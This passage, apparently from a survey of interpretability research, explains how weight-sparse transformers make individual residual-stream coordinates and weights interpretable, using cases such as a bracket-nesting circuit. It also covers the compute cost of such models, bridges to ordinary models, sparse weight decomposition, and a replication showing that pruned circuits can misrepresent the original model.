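Training can also make individual coordinates meaningful. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers trained small models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

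This constraint removes the freedom to rotate the residual stream. Suppose a hidden unit reads a two-coordinate stream with the weights $(2, 0)$. Rotating the stream by 45 degrees changes the weights to $(1.41, 1.41)$. The model's output stays the same, but the unit now needs two nonzero weights. In most of the models, the stream had 2,048 coordinates, so a random rotation would take a unit from four nonzero weights to about 2,048, far more than the constraint allows. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs is still possible, because neither changes the number of nonzero weights.

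The constraint also discourages spreading a concept over several coordinates, because each added coordinate needs its own weights. If three hidden units write a concept to the stream and five read it, storing the concept on one coordinate takes eight weights, and storing it on ten takes 80. Another operation that depends on the axes also favors single coordinates. Each block keeps only the largest quarter of the values it reads from the stream and the largest quarter of those it writes to it.

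One of these models had to decide whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. The researchers traced how it did this:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to coordinates 759, 826 and 1711.
2. An attention head in layer 2 averages this signal over the preceding text and writes the result to coordinate 1249, which represents how deeply the list is nested.
3. A head in layer 4 applies a threshold to coordinate 1249 and writes to coordinate 1079, which is positive only in nested lists and makes the model predict two brackets.

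Because the model takes an average, a long list should dilute the signal and make the model treat a nested list as flat. In tests, the model did make this mistake on long lists. Adding unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment could also make it close a flat list with two brackets. For this task, the value of one coordinate therefore helps predict when the model will fail.

Across 20 simple coding tasks, the minimal circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. But not every coordinate was readable, and in more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several units that also did other things.

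Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights instead of circuits. They removed one weight at a time and asked a language model to describe the text on which this changed the predictions. To test the description, they restored the weight only where the description applied, and separately only where it did not. They counted the weight as interpretable if the first recovered most of the lost performance and the second recovered little.

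About 15% of the nonzero weights in the OpenAI model passed this test reliably on new text. In a pair of models trained on simple stories, the rate was 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the ordinary one. It was 0.4% for Pythia-70M. Each weight connects one coordinate to one hidden unit, so the higher rates in sparse models suggest that these connections have more consistent meanings there, although most still fail the test.

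### The cost of sparse weights

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of the extra compute is needed because modern chips multiply dense blocks of numbers far more efficiently than scattered ones. Making a model sparser at a fixed size makes it worse at predicting text. Widening it while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improves both its predictions and its interpretability, as one would expect if concepts need coordinates of their own. The researchers had trouble scaling the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they doubt that weight-sparse models will ever match the most capable ones.

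They also tried to use sparse models to study ordinary ones, by training a sparse model alongside learned maps, called bridges, that translate between its residual stream and an ordinary model's. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* points out that each bridge is a kind of SAE whose features are the sparse model's coordinates. So a single coordinate of the sparse model corresponds to a direction in the ordinary model, which can be spread across many of the ordinary model's coordinates. In one experiment, the researchers changed a coordinate that represented whether a string had opened with a single or double quotation mark. Translating this change into the ordinary model made it much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

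*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a weight matrix of an existing model as $W \approx AB$, where $A$ and $B$ are mostly zeros, instead of training a sparse model. Each intermediate unit then reads from a few input coordinates and writes to a few output coordinates. On models up to Qwen3.5-27B, this method gave smaller circuits than transcoders that replaced the original computation equally accurately, and it used less than 1% as much data.

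Yan and colleagues mainly measure circuit size by counting connections to individual coordinates, which favors units that involve few of them. A transcoder feature that reads one distributed direction counts as having hundreds or thousands of connections, even though it may represent a single concept. Their circuits also tended to need fewer units, and counting units doesn't have this problem. They do not report whether the method works equally well after a random rotation of the residual stream, which would show whether the original coordinates matter.

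Sparse weights don't guarantee a simpler model either. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning the weights of an image transformer made the weights, but not the model's computation, more modular.

### Are the pruned circuits faithful?

To find circuits in the weight-sparse models, the OpenAI researchers trained a mask to keep as few units as possible while the model could still perform the task. A 2026 replication confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits and that these look interpretable, but also found that they can misrepresent the original model.

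The replication used simple English sentences. In one task, the model had to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" depending on a name, which required a circuit of about 10 units. The replication then changed the correct continuations to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A model would have no reason to learn this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 units that followed it with over 95% accuracy, so pruning can create a behavior as well as isolate an existing one.

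Some units also changed roles. When the rest of the model was ablated, one appeared to represent the gender of the first name in a sentence, but in the original model its value at the end of the sentence did not depend on that name.

In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" in sentences like "when Mia waved, Leo thanked her". The sentences used for pruning all had one male and one female name, so a circuit could either match the gender of the first name or choose the opposite gender to the second. The original model could not have been using the second rule, because it was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender. But many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong on those sentences.

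Normalization can make the units left in a pruned circuit seem to contribute more than they do in the full model. Suppose ten units each add 1 to the direction that favors the correct word, and the residual stream has a length of 100. Dividing by the length gives a signal of 0.1. If pruning leaves only one of those units but also shrinks the stream's length to 10, the signal is still 0.1, so one unit appears to have the effect of all ten. Fixing the divisor at its original value made the circuits much larger, but it improved their behavior on new sentences in only one of the two models tested.

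The replication mostly set ablated units to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits. The OpenAI researchers used averages instead, so the replication's results may exaggerate the problem for the original circuits. But averaging removes variation that the model might depend on. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* acknowledges that its circuits would not pass a stricter test, which replaces supposedly irrelevant units with values from other text.

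The criticism applies less to Marks et al. and Arora et al., who ranked units by estimated effect and did not search directly for a small set that performed the task. Their circuits could still benefit from ablated units that happen to cancel one another. One could check this by ablating many subsets of the units outside a circuit, chosen at random or to do as much damage as possible, and seeing whether the behavior survives.

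The evidence about coordinate 1249 is stronger because the complete model failed on long lists, and the failure followed the decline in that coordinate's value. Similarly capable ordinary models also made mistakes on long lists, but this doesn't show that they store nesting depth on a single coordinate.
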